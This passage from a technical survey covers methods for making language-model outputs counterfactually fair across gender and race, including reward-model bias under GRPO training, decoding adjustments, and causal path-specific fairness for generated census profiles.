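The switched texts differed in more than names and pronouns. Biographies changed from female to male used words such as "developer" and "managers" more often, and "classrooms" and "caring" less often. When male doctors became women, their title often changed from "Dr." to "Ms.". In one example, a paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners.

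Some of these changes are errors in turning the vectors back into text, which often alters numbers and place names even when the vectors haven't been edited. Avitan and colleagues allow for this by comparing the edited texts with texts reconstructed from unedited vectors, but they acknowledge that they can't completely separate these errors from the effects of the edit.

The remaining changes also don't show what a particular man's biography would have said had he been a woman, because the edit moves him towards the average woman in the data. If women in the data are more often nurses, the edit may make him more like a nurse, whether or not being a woman would have changed his career. A word-list swap has the opposite problem, because it keeps his career the same even if gender did affect it.

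Avitan and colleagues then added the counterfactual texts to the training data of a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. For each of 28 professions, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the profession for women and for men. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these 28 differences.

| Training texts | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
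| Original biographies | 86.4% | 14.3 |
| Originals with gender words removed | 85.3% | 11.2 |
| Originals and LEACE texts | 86.6% | 13.0 |
| Originals and MiMiC texts | 86.1% | 12.1 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ texts | 85.8% | 10.6 |

The added texts reduced the gap with little or no loss of accuracy. Only those made with MiMiC+, the edit that produced the most stereotyped texts, worked better than removing gender words, although Avitan and colleagues say this of the added texts in general. Stereotyped texts may help because they pair a profession with details typical of the other gender. If a doctor's biography is edited to read like a nurse's but keeps its original label, it still trains the classifier to answer "doctor".

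Part of the improvement could also come from having twice as many training texts. Adding reconstructions of the unedited vectors to the original texts would test this, but Avitan and colleagues trained a classifier on the reconstructions alone. The gap compares different women and men, so it doesn't test counterfactual fairness.

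## Training a model to answer men and women alike

A developer who controls a model's training can teach it to answer women and men alike, instead of correcting its activations or outputs afterwards. Huang and colleagues did this for the sentiment of generated text. Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta did it for the substance of whole answers in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published in October 2026. Their method works during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a chatbot helpful.

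Suppose a woman and a man each mention their gender and ask a chatbot to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. Let x be her prompt, x′ his prompt, Y the answer, and H(Y) the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Demir and colleagues require, for every possible value h,

P( H(Y) = h | x ) ≈ P( H(Y) = h | x′ )

The two answers can use different pronouns, but they violate the requirement if only the woman's answer is based on the assumption that she will interrupt her career.

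Node G represents the gender stated in the prompt. The causal graph is the one used for word swaps, so the requirement does not cover any effect gender has on the rest of the prompt.

### Deciding which prompts should get equal answers

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 counterfactual pairs, 946 for gender (female and male) and 1,636 for race (Black and white). The prompts came from public collections of health questions, chatbot requests and facts about well-known people. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote both versions of each prompt. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked them and gave each pair one of three labels, following a policy the researchers developed with domain experts.

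| Label | Pairs | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the gender or race | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if the gender or race changes what a correct answer contains. For example, it may change a health risk, or make one version of the question factually impossible.

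### Why scoring each prompt separately is not enough

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which usually comes from a reward model. This is a language model that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the answer they prefer. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Training adjusts the scores until this formula fits people's choices as well as possible:

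P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

If two answers have scores of 3 and 1, people are expected to prefer the first 88 percent of the time, and the same is true for scores of 13 and 11. Only the difference matters, so scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids comparing scores across prompts:

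1. Generate a group of answers to one prompt. Demir and colleagues use 16.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that answers with positive results become more likely and answers with negative results become less likely.

In a fictional example, the model gives two answers to each mortgage prompt. One is a plain explanation, and the other adds advice based on a stereotype of the person's gender. The table shows how a reward model might score each answer under both prompts, after any gender words in the answer are changed to match the prompt.

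| Answer | Score under the woman's prompt | Score under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| To the woman, tailored | 6 | 4 |
| To the woman, plain | 4 | 6 |
| To the man, tailored | 2 | 8 |
| To the man, plain | 4 | 6 |

This reward model adds 2 points to every answer under the man's prompt. It also adds 2 points to an answer tailored to the gender of the person asking and subtracts 2 from one tailored to the other gender. GRPO converts both the woman's scores of 6 and 4 and the man's scores of 8 and 6 into 1 and −1. The 2 extra points for men therefore have no effect, but both groups of scores train the model to tailor its answers. GRPO cannot correct this because it never compares her answers with his.

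### Identical answers with different rewards

Demir and colleagues tested whether a real reward model has such a bias. They generated answers to all the invariant pairs and kept those that contained no gender or race words to swap. Skywork, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored each answer under both versions of its prompt. The answer scored higher under the male prompt in 73.8 percent of the gender comparisons and under the white prompt in 69.0 percent of the race comparisons. The average advantage was about 0.24 points in both cases.

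For gender, the male prompt's advantage depended on which prompt had produced the answer. Answers to the male prompt scored 0.38 points higher under that prompt than under the female one, but answers to the female prompt scored only 0.09 points higher under the male one. These differences fit a constant advantage of about 0.23 points for male prompts, plus a bonus of about 0.15 points when an answer is scored under the prompt that produced it. GRPO cancels the constant advantage but not the bonus, so the model can still learn to tailor its answers to gender.

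Other reward models favour women. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of identical answers. A reward model they trained on legal advice from Reddit chose the "woman" version about 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers also fell by 9 percentage points when the better one began with "I am a man" and the worse one with "I am a woman".

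*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) finds that three reward models all change their scores for identical answers when the user's profile changes, but the direction of the change differs between models. A distressed user's profile raised scores the most in one model and lowered them the most in another. A correction designed for one reward model could therefore make another more biased.

### Four ways to compare the answers

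Demir and colleagues tried four additions to GRPO, each of which connects the two prompts in an invariant pair.

Response Matching compares the model's word probabilities. Let qₜ and qₜ′ be its probabilities for the next word under the two prompts, given the same answer so far. Training minimises

GRPO loss + λ × the average of D(qₜ, qₜ′) over all positions t

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.1. This objective is stricter than their definition because it also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

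Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and averages the results. Write τ(y) for answer y with its gender words swapped. The reward for an answer to the woman is

½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

In the example, both answers to the woman average 5, so the tailored one loses its advantage. But averaging does not penalise the gap between an answer's two scores. If the tailored answer had scored 10 under the woman's prompt, its average would be 7, which is still higher than the other answer's 5.

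Reward Expectation Matching compares the average scores of the two groups of answers. If μ is the average for answers to the woman under her prompt, and μ′ is the average for answers to the man under his, it minimises

½ (μ − μ′)²

In the example, μ is 5 and μ′ is 7, so the loss is 2. All of this loss comes from the 2 points that the reward model adds under the man's prompt. Without them, both averages would be 5 and the loss would be zero, even though half the answers are tailored. The objective can therefore penalise a difference in scale while leaving tailored answers unpenalised.

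Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves the scale problem by comparing both groups of answers under the same prompt. With y for answers to the woman and y′ for answers to the man, it minimises

½ (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))²

Under the woman's prompt, answers to the woman average 5 points and answers to the man average 3. Under the man's prompt, answers to the woman average 5 and answers to the man average 7. Both gaps are 2, so the loss is ½ × 2² + ½ × 2² = 4. If the model gave only plain answers, both groups would average 4 under the woman's prompt and 6 under the man's. The loss would then be zero, even though scores would be 2 points higher under the man's prompt.

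GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers turn this loss into an adjustment:

adjusted reward = GRPO reward − α × (own gap × own lead) + α × (other gap × other lead)

"Own" refers to the prompt that produced the answer, and "other" to its counterpart. An answer's lead is its score minus the average score of the other answers in its group. Its gaps also exclude its own score. The researchers set α to 0.1.

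For the tailored answer to the woman, the own gap is 4 − 3 = 1 and the own lead is 6 − 4 = 2. Under the man's prompt, the gap is 7 − 6 = 1 and the lead is 4 − 6 = −2. The tailored answer's reward falls from 1 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. By the same calculation, the plain answer's reward rises from −1 to −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2. The tailored answer's advantage shrinks from 2 to 0.4, so the model still learns to tailor its answers, but more slowly.

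Even a loss of zero would not guarantee equal treatment, because the loss compares only average scores. Suppose the model always recommended fixed-rate mortgages to women and variable-rate mortgages to men. If both recommendations scored 5 under both prompts, the loss would be zero.

### Results on Qwen3-4B

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and trained it on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. They then trained five copies on the invariant pairs for 1,000 steps, one with ordinary GRPO and one with each of the four objectives.

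In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) built a test called DiscrimEval from 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The test measures bias as the difference in the log odds of "yes" between groups. A difference of 1 would raise a 50 percent chance of approval to 73 percent. They found that Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. They suggested that training on human feedback might have caused this, but did not test the idea.

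In the Qwen experiment, ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also more biased, with the largest gap on DiscrimEval of the five trained models. Three AI judges also rated free-form answers on whether the advice, assumed ability and tone would be the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on gender or race unprompted. Ordinary GRPO got the lowest ratings on all four. In one example, the model wrote a class assignment on political data. For a male student, it said the assignment suited careers in technology, and for a female student, it said this let her show creativity.

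All four objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. The models stayed about as helpful as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and the judges rated Transformed Reward Expectation Matching highest. Before reinforcement learning, answers to each group scored almost the same under a given prompt. After training with the transformed objective, answers to the group named in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher on average. The starting model was unhelpful, but it was the closest to counterfactual fairness.

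Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on free-form answers. Asked about the role of a male change management executive, the model described someone who aligns change with business strategy. For a female executive, it described someone who leads change with a focus on "gender inclusivity and equality". A small difference in word probabilities hardly matters in a one-word answer, but it can build up over a long text. If the female prompt added a 1 percent chance, at each word, of starting a remark about gender, such a remark would be 95 percent likely to appear in a 300-word answer, and the text after it might develop the same theme.

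With Reward Symmetrization, the woman's answer to the mortgage question included the claim that lower incomes and career interruptions make a fixed rate safer for women, while the man got a neutral comparison. Demir and colleagues suggest that such remarks score well under both prompts, so averaging the scores does not discourage them.

The judges' ratings are an indirect measure. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how it would read for the other group, and agreement between judges was only fair. The comparison of scores under the same prompt is more direct, and it also shows that ordinary GRPO increased the difference between groups. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, did not detect this increase and showed less bias after ordinary GRPO than before it. All the results come from one small model and one reward model, so they don't show how much bias this kind of training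 adds to larger chatbots.

### When equal answers are wrong

Wang and colleagues object to treating every difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume groups should get the same treatment. They criticise DiscrimEval because it includes a decision about whether to go on a date with someone and counts any effect of that person's age or gender as discrimination.

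Each of the paper's own benchmarks has 1,000 questions on which groups should get different answers and 1,000 on which they should get the same answer. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must say which item the shop could refuse to allow at a job interview. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religion.

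They use two measures. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind that the model answers correctly, and let W be the number of questions of the second kind on which it wrongly favours one group:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always answers "the same" has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. More capable models did better on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then changed their answer to say that neither gender was.

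Demir and colleagues partly address this objection by using three labels and applying their objectives only to invariant pairs. In a second experiment, they trained the model on a mix of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts without people, using the ordinary reward for the last two groups. The judges' ratings of answers to dependent prompts fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under the two objectives tested, Reward Symmetrization and the transformed objective.

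Other results were less encouraging. The gap on DiscrimEval was as large as under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with the transformed objective also got fewer of Wang and colleagues' questions right when groups should get different answers. It did better when groups should get the same answer, but a model could do that by treating everyone alike without understanding why. The training may therefore have taught the model a general preference for equal treatment, as well as when equal treatment is appropriate.

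The labels also contain value judgements. In one pair labelled invariant, a Black user and a white user ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model trained with Response Matching told the Black user about Black-led financial institutions and community workshops. Demir and colleagues present this as a failure, but someone who chose to mention being Black might have wanted that information. They acknowledge that their labels are open to dispute. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the judges' scoring rules.

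Each label also covers the whole answer, so for a dependent pair, none of the objectives discourages a change in tone. Gender may be a good reason to change a diagnosis but not the tone in which the model delivers it. A definition based on permitted causal paths can allow the first change and rule out the second.

A model could instead decide for itself, before answering, whether the difference between men and women matters. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* reports that this step improved results, but that correcting the model's decision did not always improve its final answer. Even perfect labels might therefore not be enough.

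### Adjusting the words as the model writes

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks each word. Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, adjust a model's word probabilities by comparing them with those for prompts about other groups. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, May 2026) uses the masked copy of the prompt instead. If z is a word's score under the original prompt and z̃ its score under the masked one, the new score is

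(1 − λ) z + λ z̃

Suppose a model is four times as likely to write "doctor" as "nurse" after "he", four times as likely to write "nurse" as "doctor" after "she", and equally likely to write either when the pronoun is masked. With λ = 0.5, both ratios fall from four to two. If these are the only options, the probability of "doctor" falls from 80 to 67 percent after "he" and rises from 20 to 33 percent after "she". Only λ = 1 would make the two probabilities equal. The researchers chose about 0.6 based on their tests.

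Fayyazi and colleagues then restrict the choice to words that are likely enough under both the new scores and the masked prompt. They use other texts to set the cut-off so that the permitted words include the correct next word at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee holds on average if the new texts resemble those used to set the cut-off. It applies to each word separately, so it provides little assurance about a whole answer. It also doesn't ensure equal treatment, since permitting the entire vocabulary would satisfy it.

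On LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, the method reduced the rate of biased answers on BBQ from 27 to 14 percent. The gap between groups in hiring decisions fell from 18.4 to 11.8 points. Accuracy on maths problems fell slightly, from 47.9 to 47.5 percent, and the model generated text about 10 percent more slowly.

The improvement that Fayyazi and colleagues report on CrowS-Pairs is doubtful. The method raised the rate at which the model chose the less stereotyped sentence from 58.7 to 63.5 percent. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the ideal on this test is 50 percent, where the model favors neither kind of sentence, so by that standard the method made the model less balanced.

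Masking applies only to the prompt. If the answer contains "she", both runs of the model take the word as input from then on, and later text can depend on it. The method also weakens the effect of gender on the answer to every prompt that contains a masked word. If a man asks whether he must register for the military draft, the masked copy omits his gender, which determines the answer. A developer would need something like the labels of Demir and colleagues to decide when to switch the masking off.

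### Evidence from ChatGPT users

Most prompts in these tests state a gender or race. In real use, chatbots often get a weaker signal, such as the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues studied how names affect the answers of six OpenAI models. They generated new answers to 1.1 million real prompts from ChatGPT users, as if the user had a typically female or male name.

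GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Its ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters. Some differences arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. For example, if a model suggests an education project or an engineering project at random, it will suggest education to the woman and engineering to the man in a quarter of pairs. It will do the opposite in another quarter, so the net rate is zero.

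On a random sample of prompts, the net rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For all the other models, it stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or overall quality between answers given to women and those given to men.

Eloundou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reduced bias. In the four models they checked, harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after this stage than before it. Demir and colleagues found that it increased bias, but the experiments differed. Demir and colleagues deliberately started with a model that had little bias, and they rewarded it only for helpfulness. OpenAI's training may have included other measures against bias, and OpenAI's test counted only harmful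 stereotypes. Depending on the starting model and the reward, reinforcement learning could remove crude stereotypes from one model and teach another to tailor its answers to the user's gender.

A low rate of harmful stereotypes is a weaker standard than counterfactual fairness, which rules out any effect of gender on the distribution of answers. GPT-4o judged that the answer to the female name used simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The effect is small, and human raters often disagreed with GPT-4o about which answer was simpler. Like other swap tests, this one misses any effect of gender that passes through the rest of the text, such as how users phrase their requests.

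## Choosing which effects of sex to remove from generated profiles

An employer may accept a pay gap that arises because women and men have different levels of education, but object if women earn less than equally educated men. A method that weakens gender's effect on a whole answer can't treat these two cases differently. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method, CFG, that lets the user remove some effects and keep others.

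In one example, an analyst needs fictional job applicants to test the software of an employment service. She gives a language model a person's sex and age, taken from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. The model then writes a short story that states the person's education, employment status and annual salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary, but keep any effects that pass through education.

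The causal graph here describes a population, not a model's internal computation. Its gender node X is each person's recorded sex. Sex and age affect education, employment and salary. Education affects employment and salary, and employment affects salary. Sex and age don't affect each other, but unobserved factors may link them.

### Three parts of a pay gap

A fictional population shows how the paper divides the difference between women's and men's salaries. Let X be 0 for men and 1 for women:

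Education = 14 − X + U₁

Hours = 26 + Education − 4X + U₂

Salary = 2 × Education + Hours + 0.5 × Age − 3X + U₃

Education is measured in years, employment in hours per week, and salary in thousands of dollars. The background factors U₁, U₂ and U₃ average zero. Men are 40 years old on average and women are 42. The average man has 14 years of education, works 40 hours and earns 28 + 40 + 20 = 88. The average woman has 13 years of education, works 35 hours and earns 26 + 35 + 21 − 3 = 79, 9 less than the average man.

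Write x₀ for male and x₁ for female, Y for salary, and W for education and hours together. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the salary a person would have as a woman with the education and hours that the same person would have as a man. The paper defines a direct effect (DE), an indirect effect (IE) and a spurious effect (SE):

DE = average of Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₀), among men

IE = average of Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₁), among men

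SE = average of Y(x₁) among men − average of Y(x₁) among women

| Group | Average salary |
|---|---|
| Men as they are | 88 |
| The same men as women, with their education and hours unchanged | 85 |
| The same men as women, with women's education and hours | 78 |
| Women as they are | 79 |

The direct effect is 85 − 88 = −3, the indirect effect is 85 − 78 = 7, and the spurious effect is 78 − 79 = −1. The difference between the groups is then

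women's average − men's average = DE − IE − SE = −3 − 7 − (−1) = −9

The indirect effect is positive because it measures the reverse change, from women's education and hours to men's. Okanović and colleagues flip the signs of the indirect and spurious effects when they report results, so that the three parts add up: −3 − 7 + 1 = −9.

The spurious effect comes from a difference in age, not from sex. The women in this population are two years older than the men, which raises their salaries by 1. This hides part of the total effect of sex, which is −10.

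### Keeping the effects that pass through education

The analyst's exception for education follows the legal idea of business necessity. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it harms a protected group. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) explains that the law may still allow an employer to use a variable associated with sex if it is relevant to the job. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), a common test is whether a less discriminatory practice would be equally useful.

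In CFG, the analyst lists the variables that count as business necessities for each output. CFG permits a path from sex to that output if the path contains at least one of these variables. If the list for salary contains only education, sex may affect salary through education, including through education and then employment. CFG can still remove the direct path and the path through employment alone.

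In the fictional population, each year of education adds 2 to salary directly and 1 through longer hours, so the permitted paths contribute −3. The other paths contribute −7, with −3 direct and −4 through hours alone. The table shows the average woman's salary under different choices. The average man earns 88 in every row.

| Effects removed | Education | Hours | Salary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
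| None | 13 | 35 | 79 | −9 |
| All effects of sex except through education | 13 | 39 | 86 | −2 |
| All effects of sex | 14 | 40 | 89 | 1 |
| All effects of sex, and the spurious effect | 14 | 40 | 88 | 0 |

If the graph is correct and the list is backward closed, survey data determine the size of the permitted effects. Otherwise, they may not. A list is backward closed if, for every variable on it, it also includes each direct cause of that variable that sex affects. A list with only education is backward closed, but a list with only employment isn't, because education affects employment.

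With only employment on the list, sex could affect salary through education and then employment, but not through education directly. To compute the average woman's salary, CFG would have to use 13 years of education in the equation for hours and 14 years in the equation for salary. No real person has both values, so we can't tell from the data which values to pair. Okanović and colleagues assume that people keep their rank. For example, a woman with more education than 70 percent of women her age would, as a man, have had more than 70 percent of men her age.

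A decision based on a permitted effect can also amplify it. Suppose a difference in education lowers women's predicted chance of success in a job from 51 to 49 percent, and the employer interviews everyone above 50 percent. The women then miss out on interviews because of a two-point difference. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the permission weak if it covers only the original effect and strong if it also covers the amplification. CFG controls only the profiles, so the analyst would have to look for amplification in the software that uses them.

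### Earlier work on selected paths

Several papers from 2017 and 2018 use causal graphs to define such exceptions for statistical predictors. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if sex influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions data. Any path from sex to the decision that contains no resolving variable counts as discrimination. The paper also describes the opposite default, which permits every path except those through a proxy for sex, such as a name. It proves that one generally can't tell from the data alone whether a predictor discriminates by the first definition, because different causal graphs can produce the same data.

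Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along disallowed causal paths, and argue that which paths to disallow depends on the job. For example, a physical fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. Their method finds the distribution closest to the real one in which the disallowed effect stays within chosen limits, and makes predictions from this "fair world". It averages over the variables on the disallowed paths, which discards their information about each person.

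*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects those variables instead of averaging over them. Suppose a woman with 13 years of education works 38 hours, three more than the average for women like her. Averaging would ignore her 38 hours. The correction adds the 4 hours that women lose because of their sex, and the result, 42, still reflects that she works more than usual. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) takes a similar approach, using permitted variables as they are and replacing the others with the background factors that produce them.

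These methods work only if the data determine the effects. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic find that the conditions that would guarantee that the data do so don't hold in Nabi and Shpitser's experiments on the Adult dataset, or in Chiappa's. Nabi and Shpitser argue that when the data don't determine an effect, it is better to have no method for now than to make an improper correction.

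Removing only some paths doesn't satisfy the original definition of counterfactual fairness. With education permitted, the average woman in the fictional population earns 86, but as a man she would have had another year of education and earned 89. The original definition requires these salaries to be equal. The path-specific version changes sex only along the disallowed paths:

P( Ŷ(x on all paths) = y | evidence ) = P( Ŷ(x′ on disallowed paths, x on permitted paths) = y | evidence )

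Here x is the person's actual sex and x′ is the other sex. Her education therefore stays at 13 years and her salary at 86 on both sides.

Kusner and colleagues defend such an exception for the Berkeley admissions, arguing that applicants choose their own courses. That argument is weaker for education in general. If women have less education because universities turned them away, permitting the path through education preserves the effect of earlier discrimination.

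### Drawing profiles from a fair population

CFG doesn't rely on the language model to treat women and men fairly. It chooses the person's attributes before the model writes the story:

1. A language model lists the attributes that the prompt supplies and those it requests.
2. CFG uses survey data to estimate how often each combination of attributes occurs.
3. It takes a causal graph from a collection or asks a language model to propose one.
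4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which paths to permit, and CFG adjusts the data to create a fair population.
5. CFG draws the requested attributes from this population and tells the model to write a story containing them. It checks the story and asks again if a value is wrong.

Step 4 uses the method from *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019), which applies the rank rule to each variable in causal order. CFG doesn't need access to the model's activations or weights, so it also works with commercial models.

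The paper's theorem covers the removal of every effect of sex, with no exceptions. In this case, each equation receives x₀ instead of the person's actual sex. Write z for age and y for the generated attributes. Then

P_fair(y | x, z) = P_real(y | x₀, z)

The right side doesn't depend on x, so profiles of women and men of the same age have the same distribution of education, employment and salary. The theorem assumes that the causal graph is correct and that, among people of the same age, no unobserved factor affects both sex and the later attributes. In practice, the survey must also represent the relevant population, and CFG's estimates must be accurate.

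The paper uses men as the reference group, so the shared distribution is the real one for men. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either group. Using women would be equally fair by this standard, but it would lower the average salary of the men in the example from 88 to 78.

An analyst could get the same result without CFG by drawing the records of real men of the right age and describing them as women. For fictional people, full removal therefore requires no assumption about what a particular woman would have earned as a man. The assumption does matter if the user supplies some of the attributes that sex affects. For example, a user might describe a woman with 13 years of education and ask for her salary. Those 13 years already reflect the effect of sex, so to produce a fully adjusted profile, CFG would have to change them to 14, even though the user specified 13.

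The theorem covers the attributes but not the rest of the story. In one of the paper's examples, CFG removed all effects of sex on salary and then drew the attributes for Martha, who is between 60 and 74, went to college, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. The model added that she enjoys gardening and works as a library assistant, "a role that brings her great joy". CFG didn't choose these details, and the model was given Martha's sex before it wrote them. One story can't show that her sex influenced them, but CFG does nothing to prevent it. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that removing the measured effects doesn't guarantee stories free of stereotypes.

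### Inferring sex from salary and education

A user can also ask for attributes in the reverse order. Another prompt in the paper describes a 40-year-old who has a bachelor's degree, works full-time and earns $52,000 a year, and the model must fill in the person's sex. Salary doesn't cause sex, so there is no causal path from the supplied attributes to the answer for CFG to remove, even though salary can predict sex.

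Suppose half of all 40-year-olds are women, and 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men earn less than $60,000. The probability that someone with such a salary is a woman is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

A model that copied the real population would therefore make 60 percent of these low earners women. CFG first creates the fair population and only then looks at the supplied salary. In the fair population, 40 percent of both sexes earn less than $60,000, so the probability is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 50%. After full removal, the theorem gives

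P_fair(x | z, y) = P_real(x | z)

Age can then still help predict sex, but once age is known, education, employment and salary don't improve the prediction. If women made up 55 percent of people of a certain age, they would make up 55 percent of the profiles for that age at every salary.

If an analyst permits the paths through education, women in the adjusted population would still have less education than men, so a profile with little education would be more likely to become a woman's. The analyst might accept the effect of education on pay but not want the model to associate low education with being a woman.

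### How much of each effect remained

Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They used four populations of 8,192 records each, three from 2023 US surveys and a synthetic one, Census-Synth, whose equations they wrote themselves. They studied sex with the American Community Survey and Census-Synth, and used the other two surveys, on drug use and on health, to compare Black or Hispanic people with white people. The attributes that a language model extracted from the finished stories matched those CFG had drawn at least 98.7 percent of the time.

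They first checked whether the stories reproduced the real differences between groups when no effects of sex were removed. For the final attribute in each graph, such as salary, ordinary prompts gave average errors of 4 to 10 percentage points in these differences. Adding the real probabilities to the prompt gave errors of 2 to 12 points. With CFG, the errors were 0.5 to 0.7 points, largely because CFG chooses the values and the model only puts them into words.

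The next table shows the average size of the effects in percentage points, ignoring their direction, before and after removal. Intermediate attributes, such as income in the drug survey, can affect the final attribute.

| Effects removed | What the figures measure | Intermediate: before | After | Final: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct effect | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
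| Indirect | Indirect effect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious | Spurious effect | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three | Difference between groups | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and in the other seven it was already below 0.8 points. When CFG removed all three effects, each was small afterwards, so the small group differences weren't caused by large effects cancelling each other out. CFG also worked when the model had to infer sex. In Census-Synth, the difference between women's and men's employment fell from 8.44 points to 0.97.

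Nobody knows the true causal graph for the three surveys. The researchers used the same graph to remove the effects and to measure what remained, so an error in the graph could affect both the removal and the measurement. They also generated each set of stories only once, and their margins of error don't include variation between runs.

The test of permitted paths used only Census-Synth, where women are 9.27 points more likely than men to earn less than $50,000. The direct effect adds 6.65 points to this gap and the indirect effect adds 6.96, while the spurious effect subtracts 4.34 because the women are older on average. Removing only the spurious effect would therefore widen the gap to 13.61 points. The table shows the results when the researchers permitted the paths through education. In the last column, the model inferred sex from the other attributes.

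| Effects removed | What the figures measure | Before | After, all attributes generated | After, sex inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct effect | 6.65 | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| Indirect, except through education | Indirect effect | 6.96 | 7.26 | 6.33 |
| Spurious | Spurious effect | 4.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| All, except through education | Difference between groups | 9.27 | 4.15 | 4.06 |

The results in the second row are hard to interpret. Okanović and colleagues say that the large remaining indirect effect is consistent with the exception for education. But in the equations for Census-Synth, being a woman directly lowers employment, so part of the original 6.96 points passes from sex through employment to salary without involving education. CFG should have removed that part. We would expect an indirect effect of 7.26 points if it had removed almost nothing, although estimation error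 could hide a small reduction.

The last row is more encouraging because the gap shrank by more than half without disappearing, but it doesn't show whether CFG left the permitted effects unchanged. The researchers could have calculated the correct size of those effects from the equations. However, they report only totals, which combine the permitted effects with any unwanted effects that CFG failed to remove.

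### Who draws the graph

CFG can use a language model to propose the causal graph, so the researchers tested how well five models do this. They gave each model the names of the variables in 12 graphs, listing each graph's variables in five different orders, and compared the answers with graphs that people had reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the reviewed graph exactly in 85 percent of attempts, Gemma 4-31B in 60 percent and Llama 3-8B in 12 percent.

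Some of the mismatches were reasonable disagreements. In the reference graph for the American Community Survey, weekly hours affect the type of employer, perhaps because people who can work only part-time look for certain employers. Astra reversed this arrow in all five attempts, perhaps because employers set the hours. The choice matters if an analyst permits paths through the type of employer. In the reference graph, sex is then allowed to affect salary through hours and then employer, whereas in Astra's graph, CFG would remove any effect of sex on hours that doesn't pass through the type of employer. The researchers recommend that a user or an expert review each proposed graph.

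### Whether fairness amounts to equal rates

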